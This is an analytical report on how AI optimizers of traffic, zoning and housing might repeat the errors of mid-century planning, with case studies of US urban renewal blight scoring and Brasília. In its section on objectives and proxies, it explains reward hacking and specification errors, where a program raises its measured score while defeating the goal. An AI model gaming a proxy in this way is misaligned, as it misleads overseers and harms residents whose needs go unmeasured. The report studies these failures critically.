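# Risks of giving AI optimizers control of city systems, judged by the history of urban planning

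## The question and the terms it needs

City governments use computer programs to time traffic signals, rank buildings for fire inspection, match children with schools and decide which families get housing help first. In the middle of the twentieth century, planners rebuilt districts, and in a few cases whole cities, to meet a handful of measurable goals, and they often destroyed things they had not measured. The question is whether AI systems that optimize traffic, zoning or housing would do the same.

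Midtown in Motion, a traffic program in Manhattan, is a small example of how a goal and its measure can differ. It has adjusted signal timing on the avenues between 34th and 57th Streets since July 2011. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) gives the program's aim as reducing congestion and improving flow "for all modes of transportation", but the listed input is motor vehicle travel times, which radio sensors record. The program uses those times to grade congestion as light, moderate, moderate-heavy or heavy, and the grade determines which signal plan runs. The calculation omits how long pedestrians wait at the curb and how many people are on a bus. Pedestrians are not necessarily worse off, since engineers can set a minimum crossing time in every plan.

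### Objectives, proxies and errors

An optimizer is a person, institution or program that searches for the action that does best on a stated objective, which is a quantity someone has told it to raise or lower. This definition covers both a highway department working with paper maps and a piece of software, so planning history may bear on AI.

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what people want, as when vehicle travel time stands in for easy movement around Midtown. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) explains that designers usually choose a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimize than the real goal. A proxy that is accurate when chosen can become inaccurate later. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes the target. For example, France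 once taxed houses by their doors and windows. The number of openings was a fair guide to the size of a house, and an assessor could count them from outside. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, and rural health suffered for more than a century.

In the French case, the taxpayers adapted to the measure. A program can also find the gap between a measure and its purpose by itself. This is a particular concern with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The program tries actions and shifts toward those that earned higher rewards. Nobody writes down the rule it ends up following, so people may not have considered whether that rule is acceptable. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose.

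Behind reward hacking lies misspecification, a gap between the objective as written and what people want. Pan and colleagues divide it into three kinds, which they tested in simulated traffic and other settings. Suppose that a city wants short journeys and smooth driving, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. Its true objective might be to minimize

*C* = *T* + *λA*

where *T* is average journey time, *A* is average acceleration, and *λ* is the weight that residents would put on smooth driving if someone asked them.

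The city may include everything that matters in the formula but get the weights wrong. If it sets *λ* too low, the optimizer will allow a great deal of extra pollution to save a few seconds. Anyone who can read the formula can at least see this kind of error and argue about the number.

Or it may measure the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of journey time. In an invented example, a direct street of 5 kilometers takes 10 minutes at 30 kilometers an hour, and a ring road of 12 kilometers takes 12 minutes at 60 kilometers an hour. A program that moves drivers from the street to the ring road doubles their speed but makes each journey 2 minutes longer. This error is harder to catch in advance because higher speeds usually do mean shorter journey times.

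The remaining kind is too narrow a scope, which means measuring the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period. A city might monitor only its highways because monitoring every road is expensive. The optimizer can then improve its score by pushing congestion onto local streets. The people this harms live outside the measured area, so the city's figures will show an improvement.

### What planners could not see

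Comprehensive planning means planning a whole city or district at once from a single expert plan. Green's *The Smart Enough City* (2019) traces the idea from the British planner Ebenezer Howard to the Swiss-French architect Le Corbusier. In 1902 Howard proposed new towns with formulas for the balance of housing and jobs and for the population at which growth should move to another town, about 30,000 to 50,000. Le Corbusier's Radiant City of 1933 put homes, factories and shops in separate sectors, with residents in towers surrounded by open ground. He calculated the residents' needs for living space, playgrounds and sunlight, called the result "incontrovertible", and was proud that he had drawn it up far from the mayor's office and the voters.

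The political scientist James C. Scott calls this outlook high modernism, a strong confidence that experts can redesign society from above on scientific principles. Farrell's *High Modernism made our world* (2024) quotes Scott's phrase for it, the "rational engineering of all aspects of social life". Scott thought high modernism was one of four conditions that together produce disaster. Others had objected to such plans before him, and the main critics' objections varied.

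In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), the New York writer Jane Jacobs argued that planners had misunderstood "the kind of problem a city is". Some problems are simple and involve two or three variables. Others have what she called disorganized complexity, with so many unconnected parts that averages describe them well, as they do for an insurer's claims. A city has organized complexity, meaning that its many parts depend on each other. A corner shop needs customers throughout the day. They come from nearby homes and offices, and their presence on the sidewalk helps keep the street safe. A planner who sorts these uses into separate sectors breaks the connections between them. In Green's account of her argument, planners mistook a highly developed form of order for chaos.

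Sixteen years earlier, the economist Friedrich Hayek had made a different point, about the central direction of whole economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine not fully employed, a ship sailing half empty or an estate agent's knowledge of openings that will be gone next week. A central office cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality. Circumstances also change daily, so even a good survey goes out of date. Hayek concluded that the planner must leave these decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. Prices are less help in a neighborhood, because a safe sidewalk or a neighbor who watches the children has no price of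 its own, and a planner may get no signal when either disappears.

Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) added an account of how administrations deal with their ignorance. Scott used the word legibility for the simplification that lets an administration see, count and manage people and places. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) illustrates it with a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other towns have a Durham Road as well. Each name tells local people where the road goes, but an ambulance dispatcher cannot use them. On state maps the road is Route 77. The essay acknowledges that legibility can save lives. But simplification loses local knowledge, the practical knowledge of a place held by those who use it, much of it unwritten. Scott called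 this metis, and he thought that people acquire it only through long practice.

His best-known case is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials reduced their forests to one number, the annual revenue from timber. The figure left out fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and kindling, along with nearly every plant and animal. Foresters then replanted the land to suit this measure, with straight rows of spruce or pine of a single age. For almost a century the new forests gave steady yields at low cost. After that the soil was exhausted and growth declined steeply. The error was partly one of scope, because anyone who judged the scheme over a working lifetime would have called it a success.

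The replanting separates Scott's argument from Hayek's. Levy (2010), in a response to the essay, observes that when Scott's planners lack information, they reshape society until they can know it, and for administrative purposes they often succeed. Their tables become accurate partly because the planners have removed what the tables left out.

These diagnoses have different consequences for software. Cheap sensors can report some of the local circumstances that Hayek thought a central office could not know, although perhaps not the most important ones. Computers can model far more interacting parts than the mathematics of 1961 allowed, which partly answers Jacobs's objection. Neither advance does much to answer Scott's, because better measurement also makes it easier to rebuild a place around the measure. It is also unclear whether machine learning can absorb unwritten knowledge. Farrell points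 out that a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text, does not work by the hard rules that planners relied on, but does not have practiced local knowledge either. He leaves the question open. Green is more confident. He argues that today's "smart city" projects revive high modernism with data in place of aerial views, and he calls the damage an "inevitable result" of such thinking whatever the technology. In the same chapter he says, more cautiously, that attempts to rationalize cities "often" do long-term harm. The cautious claim is much easier to defend, since one optimizer that worked well would refute the other.

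### Degrees of control, and New York in 2026

How much harm a bad objective can do depends heavily on how much control the optimizer has. An optimizer that produces a forecast officials can ignore has less control than one that changes the traffic signals. This report distinguishes four degrees of control.

| Degree of control | Who takes the final step | Example in New York |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | An official, who may ignore the output | A forecast of the jail population |
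| The system recommends | An official, who must approve the action | Street cameras that classify vehicle noise; staff review the recordings before issuing a summons |
| The system acts within set limits | The system, on one task or in one area | Midtown in Motion, whose signal plans staff can override |
| The system acts across agencies with little review | The system | None listed |

The New York examples come from a public register that few other cities can match. Under Local Law 35, agencies must report each year on any tool that analyzes data by machine learning or similar methods, helps to make decisions, and materially affects the public. The latest edition, for 2025, lists 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) gives the same figures. Some of that growth may come from fuller reporting. The city relies on agencies to declare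 their own tools, as City & State (2026) noted in an August article about a state audit. City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) also reports that critics call the list imperfect.

Most of the tools the agencies declared come nowhere near controlling a city. The Department of Health has the most, 17, and most of those compare the genetic sequences of viruses and bacteria. Other entries in the register include Photoshop, ChatGPT and podcast-editing software. The register lists 40 tools as informative, 23 as supervised, 11 as monitored and 12 as fully autonomous. The informative and supervised tools, 63 of the 86, take no action unless an employee decides to use or approve their output.

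The 12 fully autonomous tools are less alarming than they sound. They are automatic captions and transcripts, website translation, two chatbots, an algebra tutor, a display of a student's chances of admission to a high school, and a program that looks for flooding in traffic-camera footage. The city shut down one of the chatbots in February 2026. The scale records whether an employee can intervene, without accounting for how much depends on the output. It therefore ranks a captioning program above Midtown in Motion, though a wrong caption does far less damage than badly timed traffic signals on an avenue.

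A few of the less autonomous tools matter much more. One matching program assigns places for all of the public school system's centralized admissions, from preschool to high school. A questionnaire called Homebase scores households that ask for help to avoid homelessness, and the score determines whether they qualify for the fuller services. Staff can override only a limited number of results, and they need a supervisor's permission. Each program distributes a scarce public good across the whole city, but only within a single field. Formal labels can also understate a program's influence, since an official who approves every recommendation has in practice handed over the decision.

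The list has almost no tools in the fields closest to mid-century planning. The Department of Buildings, the housing department and the Housing Authority report none. The Department of City Planning reports one, which sorts and summarizes residents' comments on neighborhood plans. An agency that reports no tools may still have helped develop one. The housing department developed a model that scores buildings for the risk that landlords will harass tenants, but the model is listed under the Department of Social Services, whose outreach staff use it. Still, nothing on the list resembles a single system in charge of streets, land and housing. For now, the danger of such a system is a prediction, and the evidence has to come from narrower programs and from the human planners who held wide powers.

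Five questions can be used to compare a clearance agency of the 1950s with a signal program of 2026: what the objective was, who set it, what it left out, what happened, and who could stop or correct it. The register has information on most of these for Midtown in Motion. The objective is less congestion, the Department of Transportation runs the program with software from an engineering firm, the input leaves out everyone who is not in a motor vehicle, and staff can override the signals. But it has no figures on the program's effects on traffic or pedestrians.

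## United States urban renewal: scoring and clearing blighted districts, 1949–1974

Urban renewal was a federal program that paid American cities to clear run-down districts and sell the land for rebuilding. Enough cities took part for long enough that economists can estimate its effects. In the *Housing Act of 1949*, Congress stated the goal of "a decent home and a suitable living environment for every American ...". By the time new funding stopped in 1974, the government had approved about $53 billion in grants (in 2009 prices) for more than 2,100 projects, according to Collins and Shester's *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States* (2011).

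### From designation to resale

A city first needed its state's permission to set up a local public agency with the power of eminent domain, the compulsory purchase of private property. The agency chose an area it considered blighted and drew up a plan for new streets and land uses. It had to hold a public hearing before buying any land. The city council had to approve the plan and find that the project needed federal aid, left as much as possible to private enterprise, and fitted a general plan for the whole city. Federal officials then decided whether to fund the project.

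The agency used federal loans to buy and demolish the buildings, using eminent domain when an owner refused to sell. It then improved the site, for example by paving roads, and sold or leased the land to a developer. The developer had to keep to the uses in the plan and start building within a reasonable time.

Cleared land usually sold for less than the agency had spent on it. The federal grant covered up to two-thirds of the loss:

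*G* ≤ ⅔ (*C* − *R*)

where *G* is the grant, *C* is the cost of buying and clearing the land, and *R* is the revenue from selling it. An agency that spent $9 million and sold the land for $3 million could receive $4 million. The city had to find the other $2 million, though it could supply parks or schools for the site in place of cash.

*C* includes an owner's compensation but not a tenant's loss, because the agency buys nothing from a tenant. Congress set a separate condition to protect tenants, which required as many decent, safe and sanitary homes as there were displaced families, at prices they could afford and within reach of their jobs. In practice, the agencies gave little help. *The Long-Run Implications of Slum Clearance* (LaVoice, 2019) cites a survey of families displaced from renewal sites in the summer of 1964, in which 70 percent had found their new homes without the agency's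 help.

### A label without a definition

An official label of blight made a district eligible for clearance, but Congress did not define the term. This left local leaders with great discretion, as Craghead notes in a Berkeley dissertation on the history of the concept. Supporters of renewal also believed that blight would spread from bad buildings to good ones nearby, which gave agencies a reason to clear both.

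In 1952 the redevelopment agency of Washington, D.C., announced a plan for the city's southwest quadrant. *The "Public Menace" of Blight* (Pritchett, 2003) describes a successful hardware store there that Goldie Schneider's family had owned for decades. The agency intended to demolish the store and transfer the land to a construction company because the store stood in an area it had designated as blighted. Schneider and Max Morris, who owned a department store, refused to sell and went to court. The Supreme Court ruled for the agency in *Berman v. Parker* (1954), holding that officials could judge the area as a whole and did not have to show that each building was unfit.

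Clearance also destroyed sound homes. LaVoice reports that official records classed 82 percent of the demolished housing units as substandard, so nearly one in five was not.

### Portland's nine indices

Some cities scored blight numerically. The Portland City Planning Commission's *A Portland Residential Blight Analysis*, which used the 1950 census and local data from the late 1950s, gave penalty points to each of the city's 61 census tracts. The staff started with 48 possible indices and judged 22 useful, but they could get data in time for only 12. They then rejected three of those, including the tuberculosis rate, the most direct measure of residents' health. Tuberculosis was concentrated in one small area, so they could not use the rate to rank the rest of the city.

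The nine that remained are below, with the scores for Tract 22.

| Index | Maximum penalty | What earned the maximum | Tract 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilapidation | 20 | 25% or more of dwellings dilapidated | 20 |
| Age | 15 | 80% or more of dwellings built before 1920 | 15 |
| House values | 17.5 | 30% or more of single-family houses worth under $5,000 | 17.5 |
| Mixed land use | 20 | Homes isolated among shops and industry, with no orderly pattern | 18 |
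| Parks | 5 | No park land | 3 |
| Crime | 10 | 90 or more offenses per 1,000 people | 10 |
| Rent | 12.5 | 70% or more of rents under $40 a month | 12.5 |
| Family income | 12.5 | 62% or more of families earning under $3,000 a year | 12.5 |
| Crowding | 7.5 | 10% or more of dwellings with over one person per room | 7.5 |
| **Total** | **120** | | **116** |

Tract 22 received 52.5 points for its buildings, 31 for its surroundings and 32.5 for its occupants. Only one tract scored higher. It was downtown and had no single-family houses, so the staff estimated its house-value penalty by assuming it would do as badly on house values as it had on everything else.

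Dilapidation supplied only a sixth of the possible points, while low house values, low rents and low incomes together supplied 42.5 points, or 35 percent. The staff regarded cheap rent as a sign that a home was undesirable. That was often true, but cheap rent was also why many tenants could live there. A district could therefore score worse on the index because it had the low rents its residents most needed. The income threshold was also harsh, since the staff counted a family as substandard below $3,000 when the average income in the city was $3,051.

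Mixed land use carried as heavy a penalty as dilapidation, although Jane Jacobs credited it with keeping streets safe. Three staff members graded the mix of uses from maps. A corner shop could only add to a tract's penalty, however many people relied on it. No index measured how long families had lived in a tract, whether their relatives lived nearby, whether they wanted to leave, or what another home would cost them.

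The scores were also relative, because the staff set the ranges for each index so that about ten tracts fell into each of six groups. If every home in Portland had improved equally and the staff had redrawn the ranges, about ten tracts would still have received the maximum. Officials can use such a score to find where conditions are worst, but not to determine whether any district is bad enough to demolish.

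The staff knew some of these limits. They warned against choosing indices that confirmed where planners already believed blight to be. They also added a map of dilapidated and low-value housing by block, because a single bad pocket could raise the score of a whole tract. They presented the survey as a quick appraisal of the city's needs. In the terms of the earlier table, it only informed officials, who still had to choose the projects. The two Portland projects in the 1966 federal records, which LaVoice tabulates, covered 92 acres. The plans gave 8 acres to housing and 34 to commerce.

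Portland City Planning Commission's *Techniques for Measuring Blight* (1965) rated individual buildings from tax assessors' cards, partly so that the city could tell whether an area needed clearance or only repair. For a single-family house, the method combined the percentage of value left after depreciation with the cost of building the same house new. Two houses that had each lost half their value would both receive 11 points for depreciation. If one would cost $5,000 to rebuild, it would receive another 6.5 points, for a total of 17.5 and a rating of "poor", while a house that would cost $25,000 would receive 1 more point, for a total of 12 and a rating of "good". The commission reasoned that anyone who spent a lot on a house would have insisted on good construction.

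When the staff checked the ratings in nine parts of the city, they found only one building that scored badly but looked sound, and its owner had improved it since the last assessment. This is good evidence that the method could find bad buildings, but the check did not test whether residents would benefit from their demolition.

### Milwaukee's alternative

Milwaukee Department of City Development's *Milwaukee's Community Renewal Program* (1964) scored the city block by block, with computers and the 1960 census. Its preferred formula was

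*I* = (3*T*<sub>dil</sub> + 2*T*<sub>det</sub> + 2*T*<sub>def</sub> + *T*<sub>o</sub> + *T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>v</sub>) / 10

Each *T* expresses how far a block was from the city average on one measure. The measures, in order, are dilapidated homes, deteriorating homes, homes with deficient plumbing, overcrowding, rent per room and house value per room. Physical condition made up 70 percent of the weight, and rent and value only 20 percent. The worst 5 percent of blocks by this formula contained 60 percent of the city's dilapidated homes, but this is not an independent test of the formula because dilapidation had the largest weight in the score.

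The department admitted that it had no independent standard of blight to test any index against. It defended using an index on the grounds that officials who look at separate figures still combine them in their heads, using unstated weights. This is a good argument for writing the formula down.

The department used rent and house value to represent everything the census left out, including light, attractive surroundings and distance from schools, churches and jobs, because it thought a survey of these things would cost too much. It reasoned that enough homes were vacant for most families to have a choice, so prices would reflect quality. Prices are a poorer guide for families whom landlords and sellers turn away, and the department acknowledged that two of its alternative indices, which relied on rent and value, could not adjust for differences between white and nonwhite households. These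 indices would also have marked public housing as a problem area, because the government kept its rents low.

Milwaukee left race out of its indices, reasoning that race did not belong in the definition of a housing problem. Portland's nine indices also omitted it. Leaving race out of a formula does not ensure that clearance will affect racial groups evenly, and the national figures show that clearance affected them unevenly.

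### The families who had to move

By June 30, 1966, approved projects had cleared, or planned to clear, more than 400,000 homes. Collins and Shester put the number of displaced families at more than 300,000, about 54 percent of them nonwhite. The total for the whole program must be higher, because detailed records stop in 1966 and new funding continued for eight more years. The 300,000 figure also leaves out people who lived alone, but it includes some families whose homes had not yet been cleared.

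The plans assigned about 35 percent of the cleared land to housing and 27 percent to streets and other rights-of-way. Industry, commerce and public buildings took most of the rest. Congress had originally required projects to be predominantly residential but later made exceptions for hospitals, universities and other uses. Public housing was a separate program under a separate agency, and LaVoice notes that renewal agencies had no incentive to build cheap homes. Clearance had moved away from the goal of better housing, since demolition reduces the number of substandard homes whether or not their residents find better ones.

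Boston's West End became the best-known example of what residents could lose to clearance. The project displaced more than 2,000 Italian and Jewish families, and the developer built fewer than 500 apartments, in high-rises for the upper middle class. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived in the district in 1957 and 1958, before the demolition. His book *The Urban Villagers* (1962) describes a working-class community whose social life revolved around relatives and old friends nearby. Gans argued that planners had confused a low-rent district with a slum. Many of the apartments were old and shabby from the outside, but they were cheap, and residents often kept the insides in good order.

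The psychologist Marc Fried studied the same people after they had moved. In *Grieving for a Lost Home* (1963) he reported that 46 percent of the women and 38 percent of the men had shown a fairly severe grief reaction or worse. For some, the sadness had lasted two years, though many others adjusted more easily. These figures show a large harm that compensation for buildings would not cover, and that a family could suffer even if its new apartment was better. An index like Portland's would not have measured this harm, and would probably have given the West End a high penalty for its low rents and old buildings.

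Black neighborhoods had similar losses. In Pittsburgh, renewal displaced about 8,000 residents and 400 businesses from the Lower Hill District to make room for an arena. The district had been a center of Black culture, with its own baseball team and a renowned jazz club.

### The evidence that cities gained

Most histories of urban renewal are hostile to it, but few of them measured what happened to cities as a whole. Collins and Shester did, for 458 cities, and their results are the best evidence in the program's favor. They wanted to estimate *β* in

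*Y* = *α* + *βU* + controls

where *Y* is an outcome in 1980, such as median income, and *U* is the city's renewal grants per resident. The controls include the same outcome in 1950, along with the condition of the city's housing and the makeup of its population. A simple comparison would mislead, because cities chose whether to take part. If declining cities applied for more money, renewal would appear to cause decline.

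Collins and Shester avoided this problem with an instrumental variable, something that affects how much renewal a city undertakes but does not otherwise affect its later prosperity. They used the number of years between a state's enabling law and the end of funding in 1974. Most northeastern states passed such laws by 1951, while Utah and Idaho waited until 1965. Each additional year brought a city about $10 more in grants per resident. The study used only the differences in grants that these delays predicted.

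"Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States" (Collins and Shester, 2013) estimates that an extra $100 per resident in federal urban renewal grants raised a city's 1980 median income by 2.4 percent, its median property value by 6.9 percent, and its population by about a tenth. Employment also seemed to rise and poverty to fall, but those estimates were imprecise. The median city received $122 per resident, so the gains were large enough to matter.

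The method works only if the delays were unconnected to growth except through urban renewal. But a state that was slow to allow renewal might also have been poorer or hostile to cities. Collins and Shester found that the timing of the laws had no relation to later incomes or property values in rural counties, as expected if the laws mattered only through urban renewal. The estimated effect of urban renewal remained when they controlled for state aid to cities and political conservatism, and when they used a different instrument, based on court rulings that held up renewal in Florida, Georgia and South Carolina. These checks make the result hard to dismiss, but most of the variation comes from outside the Northeast and Midwest, the regions that had many of the most notorious projects.

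Cities with more renewal did not end up with a noticeably better-educated population or a smaller Black share, so the data do not support the idea that clearance raised a city's averages simply by driving poor people out. The study's preferred explanation is that large cleared sites and new infrastructure made city centers more productive. But the gains were weak at the county level, so some of the growth may have come at the expense of the surrounding area. If so, a city that judged renewal by its own figures would have missed those losses.

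### Gains on average, losses for the displaced

LaVoice mapped about 200 projects in 28 large cities, including Portland and Milwaukee, and followed their census tracts from 1940 to 2000. The published version of her study, *The long-run implications of slum clearance* (LaVoice, 2024), finds that among blighted neighborhoods, Black ones were twice as likely as white ones to be targeted for clearance. The 2019 version finds that cleared tracts had more homes in need of major repairs, but that the need for repairs no longer helped to predict clearance once LaVoice accounted for unemployment, vacancy, race and other characteristics in the 1940 census.

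To estimate the effects, she compared cleared tracts with similar poor tracts in cities that had undertaken few projects. Population density fell by 13 percent and housing density by 12 percent. Median rent rose by 24 percent, and median income by 16 to 18 percent, depending on the baseline. The Black share of the population fell by 5 percentage points on average. It fell by 15 points where most of the land went to uses other than housing, while residential projects had no clear effect on it. The racial results are less certain than the others, because the Black share in cleared tracts was already following a different trend.

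Higher income in a cleared tract may reflect new residents rather than gains for the former ones, because the census recorded whoever lived there after clearance. Rents rose by a similar amount in poor neighborhoods of the same city that were not cleared, which suggests that displaced tenants were competing for a smaller stock of cheap homes. In LaVoice's economic model, clearance raises rents in a poor neighborhood both by removing housing and by improving what is left. Better-off residents may find the improvement worth the higher rent, but the poorest would have preferred the old neighborhood at the old rent. If the loss of housing outweighs the improvement, as the fall in density suggests it did, all the low-income households in the model lose. The model probably understates the harm because it leaves out the hardship and expense of moving, including the grief that Fried recorded.

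These findings are compatible with those of Collins and Shester. Suppose a city has 100,000 families, and clearance costs 2,000 of them $500 a year each while the other 98,000 gain $50 each. The city gains $3.9 million a year, or $39 for the average family, but the displaced families are much worse off. Average property values are even less informative, because a rise that makes homeowners richer can also raise tenants' rents.

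Both studies tracked places rather than displaced families, so they don't show how much a family's earnings, health or friendships suffered after it moved. *Sent Away* (2024), by Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera, measured some of these effects among slum families in Chile whom the dictatorship rehoused between 1979 and 1985. About a third received new homes on their original sites, and the government moved the rest to low-income areas on the edge of the city. Thirty-five years later, the displaced children earned 9 percent less and had 0.81 fewer years of schooling than those who had stayed. American cities did not send families to assigned estates, so the figures may not apply there, but they suggest that keeping people near their old homes can matter even when everyone gets new housing.

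City councils, state legislatures, the courts and Congress could all have corrected the American program. In 1954 Congress began to emphasize rehabilitating buildings instead of demolishing whole districts, but by the end of 1962 less than 1 percent of project costs had gone to rehabilitation. In 1959 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights asked whether cities were using slum clearance to remove Black residents, but funding continued for another fifteen years. Later policy changes also did little for families whose streets had already been cleared.

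### Looking for blight with cameras

Cities now use AI to look for some of the same things. In late 2023 San José, California, began sending a vehicle with cameras through its streets, and companies used the footage to train software to find potholes, trash and vehicles people were living in. City Detect, an American company, offers cities a similar service that uses cameras on garbage trucks to look for problems such as graffiti, illegal dumping and damaged buildings. By 2026 developers could also use vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. An inspector can ask such a model whether a photograph shows a broken window or an overgrown yard without first collecting thousands of labeled examples.

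The method has a precedent in Milwaukee, where staff graded the exterior of every structure in the city in the early 1960s. They classed 85.8 percent of housing units as good, close to the 87.7 percent rated sound in the census. The city still required interior inspections before it planned a project in detail. A camera on a truck also records only exteriors, so it can capture peeling paint but not a failed boiler. Its images also don't show whether an owner is neglectful or merely poor.

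These systems usually score a visible condition on one property, and the consequences are much milder than clearance. An inspector may send the owner a notice that allows time for repairs, then impose a fine if nothing is done. The owner keeps the land and can contest the finding or fix the problem. In *Berman*, by contrast, a store could be taken even if it was sound. Detection could also help tenants whose landlords ignore complaints. But fines are hardest on poor owners, who in some places can eventually lose their homes if they don't pay. A system that checks every street each week could multiply those fines even if it made no mistakes.

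The danger would grow if a city totaled the detections by census tract. The result would be a blight map much like Portland's, with newer data but the same omissions. Many states still allow eminent domain based on a loosely defined finding of blight, so the map could support a new round of clearance. Officials would have to designate the area and take the property themselves, because a camera system can do neither.

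## Brasília: a capital built from one plan

Unlike American renewal agencies, which cleared districts where people already lived, Brazil built its capital on a nearly empty plateau. Brasília is therefore a useful case for judging whether comprehensive planning can do harm even when it doesn't destroy existing neighborhoods.

### A promise with a deadline

Brazilian reformers had wanted to move the capital inland since the eighteenth century, and Juscelino Kubitschek promised to do it in his 1955 presidential campaign. According to the anthropologist James Holston's *Premises and Paradoxes* (1989), Kubitschek hoped the new city would bring markets to regions of subsistence farming and be a model of modern life for the rest of the country. In 1956 his government set the opening for April 21, 1960, within his term, because Brazilian presidents tended to drop their predecessors' unfinished projects.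 Critics in Congress and the press called the scheme folly, and some argued that regions where people already lived needed the money more.

The government held a competition for the design in September 1956. It supplied maps of drainage, geology and soils, and required only a basic layout and a report justifying the layout. Calculations of water, power and transport were optional. The architect Oscar Niemeyer, a director of the state building company Novacap, told competitors in a letter to provide for at most 500,000 inhabitants. The letter, the rules and the winning entry appear in Costa's *Relatório do Plano Piloto de Brasília* (2018), a reissue by Brazil's heritage institute.

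Lúcio Costa won the competition to plan Brasília in March 1957, against 25 other entries. Niemeyer, his former student, sat on the jury, and the rules allowed no appeal. Costa, who had no office at the time, apologized for the sketchiness of his entry and explained that the solution had come to him almost ready-made. He offered no population forecasts or cost estimates. A rival firm, M. M. M. Roberto, which had studied regional development and the city's economic and administrative problems in depth, shared the third and fourth prizes. The jury called Costa's plan a work of art and thought it explained everything needed at that stage. One of the jury's few criticisms was that he had not specified the regional roads, especially those to possible satellite cities.

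Brasília is only a loose example of an optimizer, because nobody scored alternative layouts against a formula and the jury passed over the most thoroughly researched entry. It resembled a powerful optimizer in the degree of control, since a single plan determined the roads, homes, shops and offices together before the city had any residents who could object.

### Sectors, roads and superblocks

Costa began with two axes crossing at a right angle, then bent one into an arc to fit the land. Ministries, courts and cultural buildings went along the straight axis. Most of the housing went along the curved one, which was also a highway. Where the axes crossed, he placed a large platform with the bus station, cinemas and restaurants.

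The separation of functions came from the Congrès Internationaux d'Architecture Moderne (CIAM), an association of modernist architects. Its best-known manifesto, which Le Corbusier published in 1941, reduced city planning to housing, work, recreation and traffic. Each of the first three would have its own sector, and traffic would connect them. Holston's *The Modernist City* calls Brasília the most complete example of this doctrine ever built. The purpose was orderly, efficient work and a city that anyone could understand at a glance.

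Costa designed the roads using highway engineering, "including the elimination of intersections". Cars would change direction on cloverleaf ramps and pass above or below other traffic, while trucks would have their own network. The goal was uninterrupted movement, which is the part of the plan closest to a measurable objective. Costa also wanted to give the ground back to pedestrians, who would have separate paths. He did not insist on complete separation because he thought the car had become "one of the family".

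CIAM's architects wanted to abolish the traditional street, with its continuous rows of buildings on both sides, because they considered it a source of disease and an obstacle to fast vehicles. The street also marked the boundary between private property and public space, and many of them hoped to replace that division with collective life.

The homes were in superblocks, large squares of apartment buildings inside a belt of trees. Costa suggested buildings of at most six stories, raised on pillars. Children could walk to a primary school inside the superblock without crossing traffic. Each group of four superblocks would share a church, secondary schools, shops and a youth club.

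The superblocks also had a social goal, though the planners did not entirely agree on it. Novacap's magazine claimed that identical facades prevented "the hateful differentiation of social classes", and that larger apartments went to officials with more dependents rather than higher rank. Costa expected some class differences to remain. He noted that planners could regulate "social gradations" by giving certain blocks a higher value, and he relied on the groups of four superblocks to bring people of different incomes together.

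### Towns for the builders

Costa wrote that shantytowns must not be allowed to form and that Novacap should provide decent, economical housing for the entire population. But he gave no site, number or budget for housing the people who would build the city. His requirement did not affect the layout, and Novacap could open the capital on time without meeting it.

By 1958 migrants had settled without permission near Núcleo Bandeirante, one of the settlements that grew up during construction. They demonstrated that June for the right to stay. Instead, Novacap moved about 4,000 people within ten days to a new site, Taguatinga, which became the first satellite town. In 1961 a campaign by the residents of Núcleo Bandeirante itself won legal status for their settlement.

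Taguatinga lay beyond what Novacap called a cordon sanitaire, an area around Brasília's artificial lake where it meant to allow no other settlement. The cordon followed the lake's drainage basin and kept the planned city compact and separate. It also left a wide stretch of open land between Taguatinga's workers and most of the jobs, which was partly why their commutes were long.

The satellite towns were partly planned. A government study recommended two or three of them in 1948, and Novacap was discussing them by 1957. The jury expected the city to expand into them after 20 years, and Costa later explained that they were meant to be built only when the planned city approached its population limit. But Taguatinga was founded almost two years before the capital opened. The planners had foreseen that the city would eventually outgrow its limits, but they had made too little provision for the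 workers it needed from the start.

The Federal District, which contains the planned city and its satellites, had about 142,000 residents in 1960 and about 1.2 million in 1980. By 1980 almost three-quarters of them lived in satellite cities, according to Holston. That leaves roughly 300,000 in the planned city and the houses around its lake, far below the 500,000 limit. In 2025 the District had almost 3 million residents, and another 550,000 people lived elsewhere in the metropolitan area. The administrative region covering most of the planned core had about 220,000 residents in the early 2020s. This region is smaller than the area used for the 1980 estimate, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the core has shrunk.

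Low density made this pattern likely. The competition documents identified 150 square kilometers as the best area for the city. Housing 500,000 people there would mean about 3,300 per square kilometer, a sixth of the density of Paris. At the same density, today's population would need 900 square kilometers. Growth had to go elsewhere unless officials abandoned the limit.

### The missing corner

While living in Brasília, Holston interviewed residents between 1980 and 1982. They called their reaction to the city *brasilite*, or "Brasília-itis". They found the identical facades monotonous and the city cold. Their days had been reduced to going between home and work, without the conversations and flirtations of an ordinary Brazilian street.

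The most common explanation they gave Holston was that Brasília "lacks street corners". One engineer had moved from Fortaleza, on the northeastern coast, in the mid-1960s. In his old neighborhood, he had gone to a corner with a bar and shop whenever he wanted to meet a friend or hear the news. In Brasília he had to visit people at home, and he saw fewer people because many were reluctant to receive guests. Nobody intended this, but Costa used highway engineering that treated intersections as interruptions to traffic, and the corner's social use was not among the four functions.

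A traffic light gives pedestrians a turn to cross, but in Brasília they had to cross at traffic circles where cars did not stop. Holston observed that everyone who could drive did so. A rule that improves traffic flow can therefore add to the traffic by discouraging people from walking.

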